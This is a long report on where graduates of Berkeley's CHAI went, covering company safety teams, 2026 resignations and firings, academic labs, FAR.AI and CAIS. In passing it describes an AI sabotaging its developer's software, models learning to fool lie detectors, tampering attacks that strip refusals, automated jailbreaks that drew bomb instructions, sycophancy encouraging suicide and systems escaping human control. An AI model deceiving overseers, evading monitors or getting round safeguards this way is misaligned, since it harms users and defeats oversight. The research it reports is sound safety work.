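The essay is evidence that a safety lead can argue publicly for regulation with his employer's support, but it mainly criticized a competitor's model. It would be stronger evidence of independence if Shah and Dragan had criticized a Google product or called for a rule that would burden Google more than its rivals.

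### Turner's resignation

Turner left Google DeepMind over a military contract. On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon listed Google as one of eight companies with agreements on using AI in classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*. Kanchwala reported in *'I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience'* that Turner thought the deal lacked safeguards against killer robots and mass surveillance, and that about 600 Google employees had opposed it.

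Turner described his efforts to stop the deal or change its terms in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, published on July 15, 2026. In his own time, he wrote a set of limits and oversight rules for government AI contracts and had experts in military and surveillance law review them. He had lunch with Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior scientists, and later wrote to the chief executive. By his account, senior managers insisted that Google wouldn't give in to the Pentagon, but nobody evaluated his proposal and the company then signed the deal quietly.

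Turner also looked for help outside Google. At a conference on safe and ethical AI, he spoke with Russell and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and was disappointed with the result. He wrote that the organization behind the conference deserved to be called the "International Association of Silence on the Ethics of AI".

This account comes only from the person who lost the dispute. He answers several objections, including that the people he criticized were saving their influence for more important decisions and that the Pentagon would have refused his terms anyway. If the Pentagon would have refused, his failure is weaker evidence of how much Google listens to its safety researchers. But he could at least have expected someone to evaluate the proposal, and he says nobody did.

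### OpenAI, Meta and Cruise

Sam Toyer completed his doctorate with Russell in 2024 and is the only CHAI graduate whom the center lists on a named safety team at OpenAI. Olivia Watkins finished the same year, advised by Abbeel and Trevor Darrell, another Berkeley professor. She studied how people can supervise AI agents and pass their own knowledge on to them. That work could be useful on a safety team or on a team improving products, and her job title at OpenAI, the same as Toyer's, doesn't show which kind she joined.

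Smitha Milli's group at Meta would count as a safety team only under a broader definition than the one used here. Milli works in New York in the AI & Society group of FAIR, Meta's research laboratory. CHAI describes their research as evaluating systems that influence people and are influenced by them, such as the algorithm that ranks posts on Twitter, and designing better goals for those systems. This work addresses a familiar problem at CHAI, in which a machine pursues a measurable goal, such as clicks, that differs from what its users want. If Milli's group were counted as a safety team, at least five of the ten positions would be in safety.

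Kurutach's case shows a more ordinary risk of working at a company, which is losing a project or a job because of a business decision unrelated to the quality of the research. He joined Cruise after a doctorate with Abbeel and Russell on how machines learn models of the world and plan with them. General Motors later gave up on Cruise's robotaxis and combined the remaining technical work with its own development of driver assistance. Cruise laid off about half of its staff in February 2025. CHAI's listing doesn't show whether Kurutach went to General Motors, moved elsewhere or had already left.

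The destinations of three other students, Erik Jenner, Johannes Treutlein and Micah Carroll, are less clear. CHAI still listed all three as current students in September 2026, but its list is out of date in places, and Carroll has probably finished. The table excludes all three for lack of a dated job title.

### From a doctorate to a company job

Researchers who join AI companies usually start building a research record years before they apply. Russell's *Progress Report* (2023) lists 32 papers by CHAI's student researchers in a single year, several of them written by people who later took different career paths. Toyer, Emmons, Jenner and Adam Gleave, the founder of FAR.AI, worked on *imitation*, a software library for training AI to copy demonstrated behavior. Dennis and Gleave were among the researchers who beat a superhuman Go program with a strategy that wouldn't fool a person.

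For an employer, the library is evidence that its authors can write reliable code together, and the Go result is evidence that its authors can find a serious weakness in a system that appears to work. Both skills are useful on a company safety team. More theoretical papers may matter less to employers. For example, the proof by Emmons and colleagues about teams of identical players shows mathematical ability but gives little indication of whether someone can improve a commercial model.

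An internship during the doctorate lets the company and the student try each other out without committing either. Erdem Biyik spent part of 2021 at Google, where he took his methods for teaching robots and applied them to recommender systems, the software that suggests what to read or watch. He then took a postdoc at Berkeley and a faculty job.

By late 2025, Shah preferred people who would get a known solution working to people who would look for an ideal one and write a paper about it. His team especially needed software engineers, although it still valued good research judgment. He said Google DeepMind was hiring considerably fewer people than Anthropic or OpenAI. So many applicants were using AI to write their applications that the team expected to hold fewer open calls. If other employers do the same, a good reference from someone they know will matter more, which would favor students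 from a center whose graduates already work for them.

The job gives researchers access to models and tools that a university can't provide. Someone on Shah's team can test whether a new set of training data makes Gemini safer and whether it damages some unrelated ability. An outside researcher can usually test whether the data makes a smaller model safer, but not whether it damages Gemini's other abilities. Access is limited even inside the company. Shah and colleagues recommend that few people be able to access a model's weights on their own, because anyone who can copy the weights can steal the model.

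In return, company researchers give up some control over what they publish. Shah said a company might have good reason to keep private the details of tests of whether a model can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, as well as technical advances that competitors could copy. He also holds back test results when he expects the test to change, because the old results would be hard to compare with those from the new version.

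Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, a model released in late 2025, shows why critics find this unsatisfactory. Google had to decide whether the model had reached a dangerous level of hacking ability. In one test, the model solved 11 of 12 challenges. In one challenge it found an easier path than the designers intended, and Google counted that as a success after its experts judged that the model could probably have taken the harder one too. A second test was important in ruling out the dangerous level, but the report gave no numbers for it.

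Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, accused the company of hiding inconvenient information. Shah replied that the test was good enough to support the decision but was still changing, and that the company publishes detailed papers on its tests once they are stable. Even if that is true, readers of the report could not check the conclusion. Shah proposes letting independent auditors examine the tests and the answers directly, which he thinks would tell them far more than a published score.

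### The dispute over working inside AI companies

In the fall of 2026, people began to argue publicly about whether safety researchers should work at these companies at all. Two more researchers, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, resigned from Google DeepMind in September. According to Kanchwala's *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'*, Chughtai warned that AI might be advancing faster than the research needed to align it. Hindustan Times' *Google DeepMind researcher quits with grim warning on AI causing ‘immense harm’* (2026) reported that Engels, who had been on the AGI safety team, thought AI could cause immense harm within five years.

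On October 8, Bengio published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The next day OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. None of the three is listed among the alumni, researchers or fellows on CHAI's page.

The Associated Press reported that OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and of breaking its rules on sensitive information. They disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI denied firing them for raising safety concerns or speaking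 out.

The public record doesn't show who was right about the rules. But the case matters to Shah's proposal for outside auditors, because auditors need employees who are willing to talk to them. Staff who don't know which conversations could get them fired will probably say less, even at a company that officially supports outside testing.

People left for different reasons. Later in October, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned from Google DeepMind over its existing military contracts. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) contrasted her reason with fears of an AI apocalypse. Turner had also left over a military contract. Even excellent work on misalignment by a safety team would not have answered either objection, because both concern what customers may do with a system that works as intended.

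Leaders of AI companies often agree with their critics about the danger. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, said in September 2026 that AI's abilities must not advance ahead of safety. 凤凰网 reported that he also thought it was worth considering a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow the release of the most advanced models without stopping research. Such statements matter little to the argument unless they lead a company to give something up.

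People who stay at these companies can make a strong case for doing so. Only the companies building the most capable models can decide which safety methods go into them. *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, 80,000 Hours' 2023 summary of his views, says it isn't enough for humanity to discover how to align AI. Managers at the companies also have to choose the right methods and know how to apply them. If everyone who cares most about safety resigns, the managers will still make those choices, but with worse advice. The companies are unlikely to stop building these models, and less worried people may fill the empty posts.

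The argument is stronger if the greatest danger comes before a model's release. An AI working inside its own developer may have access to company computers, research and perhaps the files that define the model, and outsiders can't monitor it. If it tried to plant a weakness in the company's software, a safety researcher on the staff might be the first person to see the evidence. Shah thinks such evidence could change minds inside the company and in government. He sees disagreement about whether AI is dangerous as the main obstacle to a global pause. He thinks AI probably won't turn against people, but he considers the possibility serious enough to spend his career on.

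80,000 Hours' *AGI disagreements and misconceptions* includes Mowshowitz's argument against working at AI companies, in which he makes an exception for some safety roles.

The case for leaving is that safety staff help a company more than they restrain it. A respected safety team reassures customers, regulators and new employees, whether or not managers follow its advice. Its research can also improve the product. MONA, for example, might improve a model's performance as well as its honesty, and a company can sell a more reliable model for more purposes. The company is certain to benefit, but the team can restrain it only if managers choose not to overrule the team.

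Much of the disagreement is about what happens when safety is expensive. There is fairly good evidence that safety staff influence technical details. Shah said that Google DeepMind checks every model before launch for behavior such as helping to write suicide notes or inciting violence, and doesn't release it if the results are bad enough. But those checks protect the company's reputation as well as its users, so a company with little interest in long-term safety would have reason to run them too. Turner's account is evidence that safety staff have much less influence over major contracts. Neither account shows what Google would do if Shah and Dragan advised against releasing a profitable model because of a risk that most of their colleagues doubted.

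Shah and colleagues point out that restraint by one developer may achieve little if a less careful competitor goes ahead. This makes a good safety team at one company less likely to prevent a disaster, but resignations from the more careful companies could let the others take the lead. Only rules that apply to every company would avoid this problem, which is one reason Shah prefers industry standards to promises by individual companies. An employee can argue for such rules, as Shah and Dragan did in their essay, but someone who has left can criticize a former employer more freely.

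The answer may also depend on the kind of work a person does. Shah believes his team has more good ideas than it can implement, and that company safety teams probably affect the technical safety of AI systems more than anyone else does. If he is right, an engineer who can add one more safeguard to Gemini has a stronger reason to stay than a researcher who mainly contributes new ideas, because ideas can reach a company from outside. When Wiblin asked which outside research had helped Google DeepMind most, Shah named the work of Redwood Research, a small nonprofit, on monitoring and controlling untrusted AI.

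## Graduates and postdocs who became professors

Professors can also develop safety methods outside the companies, and they train others to do the same. Under the broad definition, six former CHAI students and postdocs have faculty posts. The table gives the latest rank on record for each.

| Professor | University | Latest rank on record | Group | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | MIT | Associate professor without tenure, since July 2025 | Algorithmic Alignment Group | AI alignment and oversight |
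| Jaime Fernández Fisac | Princeton | Assistant professor, August 2026 | Safe Robotics Lab | Robots that stay safe around people |
| Dorsa Sadigh | Stanford | Assistant professor, CHAI's list of September 2026 | ILIAD | Robot learning, human-robot interaction |
| Andrea Bajcsy | Carnegie Mellon | "Prof", May 2023 | Intent Lab | Robots that interact with people |
| Karthika Mohan | Oregon State | Assistant professor, CHAI's list of September 2026 | No group on record | Causal inference, AI safety |
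| Erdem Biyik | University of Southern California | Assistant professor, CHAI's list of September 2026 | No group on record | Robots that learn from human feedback |

CHAI's list is a poor guide to rank. According to MIT EECS's *Department of EECS announces 2025 promotions and appointments* (2025), MIT promoted Hadfield-Menell on July 1, 2025, but CHAI still lists him as an assistant professor. His new rank is the last before MIT's tenure decision. CHAI may have missed other promotions too. Sadigh finished her doctorate in 2017, and Stanford HAI (2025) made her a senior fellow, so her entry could well be out of date.

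Jaime Fernández Fisac arrived at Princeton in August 2020, according to his Safe Robotics Lab. This supports CHAI's start date over the one in Russell's report. Princeton Engineering's page *Jaime Fernández Fisac* still listed him as an assistant professor in August 2026.

### How a faculty post multiplies training

Some doctoral students become professors and admit doctoral students of their own. Suppose a professor admits one student a year, each student takes six years to graduate, and the professor retires after 30 years. The first student graduates at the end of the sixth year and another graduates every year after that, so 25 have graduated by the time the professor retires.

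A professor's total number of graduates is zero for the first five years, which is why professors who started in 2020 or 2021 have had few so far. Princeton's Safe Robotics Lab announced that Haimin Hu defended a thesis in August 2025, five years after Fisac arrived, and that Zixu Zhang defended one in April 2026.

Hadfield-Menell has no shortage of applicants at MIT. On his page, *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, he asks prospective students to fill in a form instead of emailing him, because he can't reply to everyone fairly. He typically doesn't meet them outside the normal admissions process.

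Students also cost money, and professors spend much of their time raising it. Sadigh has won early-career awards from the National Science Foundation and the Air Force's research office, as well as faculty awards from Google and Amazon. Hadfield-Menell has an early-career fellowship from AI2050, a program of the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. Some students bring their own funding, so a donor can enlarge a safety group without giving the professor a grant. According to SCAI's *Stephen CASPER* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, supported the MIT doctorate of Stephen Casper, one of Hadfield-Menell's students.

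Professors also teach students outside their research groups. Hadfield-Menell has taught introductory programming, robotics, a seminar on AI alignment and a course called "AI: Decision-Making and Society". MIT EECS credits him with adding an ethics module on robotics. Far more students take these courses than join his group, though the courses probably change fewer careers.

### Hadfield-Menell's students at MIT

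Hadfield-Menell's group studies how to examine the inside of AI models, how to learn reliably from human feedback, and what institutions are needed to oversee AI. In AI2050's *Community Perspective*, he argues that we should expect Russell's King Midas problem because people probably can't give an AI system a complete description of what they value.

The group's website lists papers but not members, so the table is incomplete. It includes the people with documented ties to Hadfield-Menell, plus Stewart Slocum, a coauthor whose adviser is not on record.

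| Person | Tie to Hadfield-Menell | What came next |
|---|---|---|
| Stephen Casper | Doctoral student, finished in 2026 | Assistant professor, Harvard Kennedy School |
| Andreas Haupt | Doctoral student with four supervisors | Stanford postdoc from fall 2024; Schmidt Sciences by June 2026 |
| Julian Yocum | Master's student, 2023–2024 | Doctoral student at Berkeley from 2024 |
| Rachel Ma | Doctoral student, in third year | Still at MIT |
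| Phillip Christoffersen | Doctoral student, undated | No later job on record |
| Stewart Slocum | Coauthor | Anthropic Fellows Program, October 2025 |

Casper is the Algorithmic Alignment Group's first known graduate to become a professor. He had worked with CHAI before starting his doctorate at MIT, according to ERA Fellowship's *2024 Mentors* (2024). With his departure, the group loses an author of 20 of the 31 papers it lists from 2022 to 2025.

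His thesis is about tampering with models. In a tampering attack, a tester changes a model's weights, or the numbers it computes while preparing an answer, and then checks whether it still refuses harmful requests. An ordinary safety test checks for refusals without changing the model.

The difference matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. If a little extra training on harmful data removes the safeguards, the ordinary test makes the model look safer than it is. Developers can also attack a model in this way during training, so that it learns to behave well even after someone tampers with it.

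Casper's opinions show that a student may not share the aims of the people who trained him. In a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 to 10 percent and supported a pause in AI development. But he said he would like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. He worries about a few companies controlling extremely powerful AI, and aligning it with a company's goals wouldn't solve that problem.

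Casper thinks the world lacks good governance more than it lacks technical knowledge. In 2025 a version of ChatGPT flattered its users so much that it sometimes encouraged suicide. He argued that researchers had understood the problem well enough by the end of 2023 to prevent this. He expects careless or malicious people to cause 10 or 100 catastrophes for every one that surprises a careful developer. His examples come from systems that people could still correct after something went wrong, so they are weaker evidence about a future system that could resist correction.

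Harvard Kennedy School is a school of public policy, and Casper is also affiliated with Harvard's engineering school. He told Shapira that he split his time about equally between technical safeguards and governance, and that he might give up the technical half if open-weight models became much harder to tamper with. According to his Harvard biography, he has never worked for a big technology company and never will.

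According to Yocum's *CV*, Yocum studied at MIT as an undergraduate, interned at CHAI in 2023, returned to MIT for a master's degree in Hadfield-Menell's group, and started a Berkeley doctorate with Russell in 2024. The doctorate is about how neural networks represent the world, but the internship and master's research were about contracts between AI agents. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell wrote a 2022 paper on how contracts can help selfish AI agents cooperate, and Yocum extended the idea to agents built on language models.

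A simple game shows how such a contract works. Two agents each earn 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 5 and the other agent earns nothing. Each agent does better by cheating, whatever the other one does, so both cheat and earn 1 point each.

If they first sign a binding contract under which a cheater gives the other agent 3 points, cheating against a cooperative partner earns 5 − 3 = 2 points, less than the 3 points for cooperating. Cooperating with a cheater earns 0 + 3 = 3 points, more than the 1 point for cheating back. Both agents should therefore cooperate. During the CHAI internship, Yocum tested contracts between agents in the video game Minecraft and found that the agents could write and respond to contracts in ways that left all of them better off. The resulting paper had authors from both groups, including Hadfield-Menell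 and Russell.

Haupt is harder to credit to one professor. Stanford HAI's *Andreas Alexander Haupt* lists three other supervisors, the economists Alessandro Bonatti and Eric Maskin and the computer scientist David Parkes. By June 2026 Haupt was a fellow-in-residence at Schmidt Sciences, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab said he studied how algorithms represent people with different preferences. He also argues for testing AI together with the people who use it, rather than on its own.

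Less is known about the others. Christoffersen was working on reinforcement learning with several agents. Ma's page, *RACHEL MA*, describes research on AI that helps people with everyday tasks and adapts to their preferences. Slocum wrote a 2025 paper with Hadfield-Menell on learning from people with diverse preferences. *Believe It or Not* (2025), a later paper by Slocum, Minder and colleagues, tested whether a language model really believes a false fact that researchers have trained into it, and found that with one training method it often does.

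Biyik, also a student of a CHAI graduate, became a professor before Casper did. He earned his doctorate under Sadigh at Stanford in 2022, then spent a year as a postdoc with Russell and Dragan before joining the University of Southern California. Sadigh's own doctorate overlapped with CHAI for only about a year, so the center deserves little credit for her students' careers. Biyik, Casper and Yocum also had direct ties to CHAI, so a count of alumni that adds the students of graduates could count them twice.

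### Robots and AI safety

Of the six professors, only Hadfield-Menell leads a group whose stated subject is AI alignment. Judging by their titles, seven of the group's 31 papers are instead about copyright, recommender systems or game theory. Mohan lists AI safety as one of her interests, but her main field is causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations. The other four professors work mainly on robots.

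Whether that work counts as AI safety depends partly on which problem a robot is solving. In one project, the robotics research was also research on CHAI's central safety problem. Fisac, Vael Gates and Hadfield-Menell worked together at Berkeley on a version of the assistance game in which the person tries to teach the robot and the robot knows it. Earlier solutions had assumed that both players were perfectly rational and could agree on a plan in advance. Theirs instead used models of human teaching from cognitive science, and CHAI reports that this seemed to make robots more competent partners.

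Much of Fisac's other work is about avoiding physical harm. Suppose a program is driving a car at 20 meters per second toward a wall, and the brakes can reduce the speed by 8 meters per second every second. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the braking rate, or 400 / 16 = 25 meters. A safety filter lets the program drive until the car is 25 meters from the wall, then takes over and brakes.

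But the filter's estimate of the braking rate could be wrong. If the road might be wet and the rate might be only 5 m/s², the car could need 400 / 10 = 40 meters to stop, so a filter that accounts for this uncertainty intervenes at 40 meters. Fisac worked on this problem at Berkeley, combining safety guarantees with robots that learn. In June 2025, a member of his Princeton lab presented a safety filter for car racing.

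According to CHAI, Fisac hopes that work on safe robots in the short term will provide insights into the long-term problem of AI safety. He also thinks that robots that win people's cooperation will be safer than robots that merely protect themselves against people who ignore them.

The hope is reasonable, but the two problems differ in important ways. Everyone agrees that hitting the wall is a failure, and physics gives the distance at which a crash becomes unavoidable. There is no such formula for a chatbot that misleads its user, and the user may never notice. Much of AI safety research is also about systems that might try to deceive the people testing them, which a car doesn't do.

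Fisac's Safe Robotics Lab has started to work on chatbots too. In April 2026 it announced that a conference had accepted Kaiqu Liang's paper on misalignment in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to earn better ratings. Advice that sounds good can turn out badly, so Liang's method, hindsight simulation, shows people a simulated result of following the model's advice before they rate it.

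Fisac's page *Jaime Fernández Fisac* also lists him as an inaugural member and program co-chair of the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence. This appears to be the organization Alex Turner mocked for its silence when he left Google DeepMind.

The connection is strongest where robots learn from people's preferences. Biyik studies how a robot can choose the questions it will learn most from. Suppose a robot doesn't know whether a woman wants it to hand her a cup quickly or gently. It may learn this from one answer if it asks her to choose between a fast, rough movement and a slow, gentle one, but it learns nothing if the two movements are equally fast and equally gentle. Companies use similar comparisons to train chatbots, so a method that needs fewer questions, or a flaw in the way people answer them, can matter for both robots and chatbots.

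Sadigh, Biyik and Hadfield-Menell co-wrote a 2023 paper on the limitations of RLHF with Casper, who led it, and 28 others. The paper is good evidence that robotics specialists take part in AI safety research, although with so many authors it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

Most of what these robotics groups do is further from AI safety. Sadigh's group, Stanford ILIAD, lists Ajay Sridhar's interest as robots that keep improving with experience and Sriram Yenamandra's as computer vision and robot learning, without mentioning safety for either. A more capable robot may be safer if it drops fewer things, but it may also do more harm if its goal is badly chosen. Counting all six professors as AI safety researchers would exaggerate the size of the field, but counting only Hadfield-Menell would leave out work, such as Liang's, that deals directly with how AI models go wrong.

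### Where the route fails

Faculty jobs are scarce because each professor trains many people. If a professor trains 25 people and the number of professorships stays the same, on average only one of the 25 can get a similar post. New positions in AI improve the odds, but most graduates still have to find other work.

Many candidates for professorships wait in postdocs. In September 2026 CHAI still listed Paria Rashidinejad, Michael Cohen, Khanh Nguyen, Cameron Allen and Ben Plaut as research fellows and gave no later jobs for them. The list may be out of date for some of them, since Russell had already reported Rashidinejad's postdoc in May 2023 and a CHAI fellowship normally lasts three years at most. Allen was still writing papers with Yocum in 2025. Nguyen came to Berkeley after a year as a postdoc at Princeton, so CHAI was at least a second temporary post.

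Several of the fellows work more directly on AI safety than most of the six professors. Cohen has identified conditions under which an advanced planning system would escape human control to control its own inputs, and has designed idealized systems that avoid those conditions. Plaut studies how models handle unfamiliar inputs, because he thinks many safety failures begin with them. Nguyen works on AI agents that ask for help when they are uncertain. If universities don't hire people like them, the center's strongest safety specialists won't get to train their own students.

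Candidates who get a faculty post then have much less computing power than a leading company. One response is to choose questions that don't require a huge model. Casper's tampering research suits a university because the weights of open models are free to download. But his results may not apply to the strongest closed models, which outsiders can usually study only by sending prompts and reading the outputs. Casper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper that such access isn't enough for a rigorous audit.

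Robotics groups have depended less on giant models, since many of their experiments need a robot arm and a student's time, but that may be changing. At Carnegie Mellon, Ran Tian wrote a thesis on safe and aligned robots "in the Era of Robotics Foundation Models". Foundation models are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.

Tian's next step shows another way the route fails. Bajcsy's group, the CMU Intent Lab, lists Tian and Ravi Pandya as doctoral students who left in 2025. Tian went to NVIDIA's autonomous-driving research group and Pandya to Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company. Both had joined the lab only two or three years earlier, so they had probably begun their doctorates elsewhere. Tian also had a second adviser at Berkeley.

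Some students in related fields make the same choice. Josh Kang, a 2026 Berkeley graduate who studied AI agents that collaborate with people, told BAIR that he was joining the AI company Mistral.

The graduates who joined companies may make cars or chatbots safer, and their employers can put their work into use sooner than a university could. But they won't admit doctoral students, so the line of advisors and students usually ends with them. Among the second-generation graduates with a known job, only Casper and Biyik have faculty posts that let them continue it.

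A professor can also work for a company without leaving the university. From 2020 to 2024, including his first three years at MIT, Hadfield-Menell was an executive at Preamble AI, which sells AI safety services. He kept his students, but such work leaves a professor less time to advise them.

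## Graduates who founded or joined nonprofits

A nonprofit can employ a team of engineers like a company and publish most of its findings like a university. Five of the 15 former doctoral students on CHAI's roster worked at nonprofits in September 2026. Two of them, Adam Gleave and Dan Hendrycks, run organizations they helped found in 2022. The table also includes Thomas Krendl Gilbert, whose employer is hard to classify.

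| Person | Organization | Latest title on record | Still there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Gleave | FAR.AI | Chief executive, November 2026 | Yes |
| Dan Hendrycks | Center for AI Safety | Executive director, November 2026 | Yes |
| Lawrence Chan | METR | Member of technical staff, CHAI's list of September 2026 | Probably |
| Daniel Filan | MATS | Research manager, CHAI's list of September 2026 | Probably |
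| Vael Gates | FAR.AI | Head of community, CHAI's list of September 2026 | Unclear |
| Thomas Krendl Gilbert | Hortus AI | Chief executive, CHAI's list of September 2026 | Probably |

### How FAR.AI began

Gleave was still working on his doctorate with Russell in July 2022, when he announced the new organization in *Introducing the Fund for Alignment Research (We're hiring!)*. He led the fund, which later became FAR.AI, with Scott Emmons, also a Berkeley doctoral student; Claudia Shi, a doctoral student at Columbia; and Ethan Perez, who had just finished a doctorate at New York University.

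The founders of the Fund for Alignment Research had noticed that many academic and independent researchers wanted more collaborators but had no good way to hire them. Many talented people also wanted to work on AI safety but couldn't find a way in. The fund would hire engineers and lend them to researchers, at first for free.

Another nonprofit, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), was already helping university groups with hiring, and it employs Russell's assistant at CHAI. BERI mostly hired people its partners requested, while the new fund recruited, trained and managed its own engineers. If more researchers wanted help than its engineers could provide, the fund would choose the projects it thought most promising.

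The engineers worked mainly on the four leaders' own projects. The fund was also testing the arrangement with the research groups of David Krueger at Cambridge and Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who later co-founded the nonprofit Transluce. The fund offered engineers contracts of six to 12 months at $50 to $100 an hour, or roughly $100,000 to $200,000 for a full year.

Open Philanthropy gave $425,800 so that Perez could hire four engineers to study misalignment in language models. It later granted another $463,693 over 18 months, and dated its earlier support to October 2021, nine months before the fund was announced.

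The fund operated under another charity, the Players Philanthropy Fund, for most of 2022. It incorporated as a research nonprofit that October, according to FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency*. The announcement doesn't mention Karl Berzins, whom FAR.AI now lists as Gleave's co-founder. Gleave's website, *Adam Gleave*, dates his doctorate to 2022, a year earlier than CHAI does.

### FAR.AI's research, events and budget

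By the end of 2023, FAR.AI had become a research organization with its own projects. *What's New at FAR.AI* (2023) reports that it had produced 13 papers and had the equivalent of 11.5 full-time staff: five in technical roles, three in operations, 1.5 in communications, and Gleave and Berzins.

According to *2023 Alignment Research Updates* (2023), Jérémy Scheurer and others used written feedback to train a model to summarize text with only 100 samples from people. Written comments such as "this leaves out the date" show developers what is wrong with a summary, whereas in ordinary RLHF a person only picks the better of two summaries.

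Another FAR.AI project looked for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Such a problem would grow as companies built bigger models, so someone would have to work on it deliberately. The project found only a few examples. Other researchers then showed that performance on many of these tasks gets worse at first but improves again once the models are large enough, which is fairly reassuring.

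Apart from its attacks on Go programs, FAR.AI's more recent work is largely about deception. Gleave discussed one experiment in *Full-Stack AI Safety*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Researchers can build a "lie detector" that checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception, and penalize the model in training whenever the detector goes off. But the model may learn to fool the detector instead of telling the truth. FAR.AI's results supported this worry but suggested that the method could still make models more honest. Gleave wanted to test it on much larger open-weight models. If it worked, he would show companies versions of those models that were less deceptive and just as useful.

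FAR.AI also spends much of its effort on bringing researchers together. In 2023 it worked with CHAI and the Ditchley Foundation on a meeting of senior AI scientists from several countries, which Russell helped convene. Its alignment workshop in New Orleans that December attracted about 140 machine learning researchers. Two years later, more than 300 people came to the San Diego workshop, FAR.AI's largest so far, as Gleave (2025) noted in *AI in 2025*. A policy conference in Washington in 2025 drew about 150 people. FAR Labs, its shared office in Berkeley, opened in March 2023 and ran at cost or a slight loss.

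FAR.AI's funding grew sharply in 2025. The nonprofit announced in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) that funders had committed more than $30 million during 2025. The main funders were Coefficient Giving (the new name of Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and the AI Safety Fund. Funders can spread commitments over several years, so the total is not FAR.AI's annual budget.

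FAR.AI planned to use this money to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year, support at least 20 fellows annually and start a technical governance team. It also aims for three to five "major technical breakthroughs" by 2028, but without a definition of a breakthrough, outsiders will struggle to judge whether it succeeds.

### The Center for AI Safety

Hendrycks founded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in San Francisco with Oliver Zhang in 2022, the year he finished at Berkeley. As a student, he researched how models perform in situations that differ from their training. He also led the team that made MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects that AI companies used for years to compare their models.

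CAIS has been much more involved in public debate than FAR.AI. In its review of the year, the Center for AI Safety (2023) said that reducing the risks of AI requires both research and regulation.

CAIS is best known for a one-sentence statement, published in May 2023, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) lists four of Anthropic's co-founders among the signers: Dario Amodei, its chief executive; Daniela Amodei, its president; Jared Kaplan; and Chris Olah.

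Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said his government was looking at the matter very carefully, and the president of the European Commission quoted the whole statement in her annual address. CAIS concluded that the statement had significantly affected the thinking of leaders in Britain and the United States. The politicians' reactions show that the statement got their attention, but they are weaker evidence that it changed what any government did.

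Critics argued that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Hendrycks replied that societies can deal with several risks at once. That is true in principle, but politicians have limited time, so his reply doesn't fully answer the objection.

CAIS has also developed tests of how AI systems behave. In MACHIAVELLI, an AI agent plays text-based adventure games and earns points for reaching its goals. The researchers also score its conduct on 13 measures of behavior such as deception, rule-breaking and the pursuit of power. An agent that reaches the throne by lying to its allies would score well in the game but poorly on behavior. CAIS now publishes results from several tests on its AI Dashboard, which it introduced in its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*.

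Another 2023 project showed how to automatically bypass the safeguards of GPT-4, Claude, Bard and Llama 2. With the right text added to a request, the models would give instructions for building a bomb. CAIS credits this work with starting the field of automated attacks on language models.

CAIS's most useful service to other researchers may be providing computing power. In February 2023 it opened a cluster that AI safety researchers can use for free. By November about 200 people were using it for 63 projects, and they had produced 32 papers. CAIS surveyed the research groups, and 70 percent of those that replied said their project would have been impossible at its current scale without the cluster. Groups that receive free computing have a reason to praise it, but the cluster does address a shortage of computing power in university research, and it helps researchers who stay at universities.

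The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also brings in people from other fields. In 2023 it paid for a dozen academic philosophers to spend seven months on AI safety, and they wrote 21 papers. In 2026 it offered a three-month summer fellowship for scholars in economics, law, international relations and related fields (*AI Safety Newsletter #69*).

### The 2026 statement about Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS helped publish a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control.

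CAIS has described its role in the statement in different ways. Its press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), said that CAIS had joined a coalition in signing it. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks wrote in *AISN #86* (2026) that CAIS had led the effort and that the statement had more than 1,000 signatures.

According to Constantin (2026), CAIS accused Anthropic in *‘Not a safe AI company’* of warning the public about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage. CAIS also said that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development even if its competitors kept going, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

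The signers included Judea Pearl, a Turing Award winner; Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute; and Guillaume Verdon, whose movement wants AI to advance as fast as possible. Hendrycks said the signers disagreed about almost everything but were all worried by a company that had come to believe everyone would benefit if it won.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a careful developer can also succeed commercially, and that it remained true to that vision. This response defends the company's overall strategy but doesn't answer the critics' charges about investors, pauses or lobbying.

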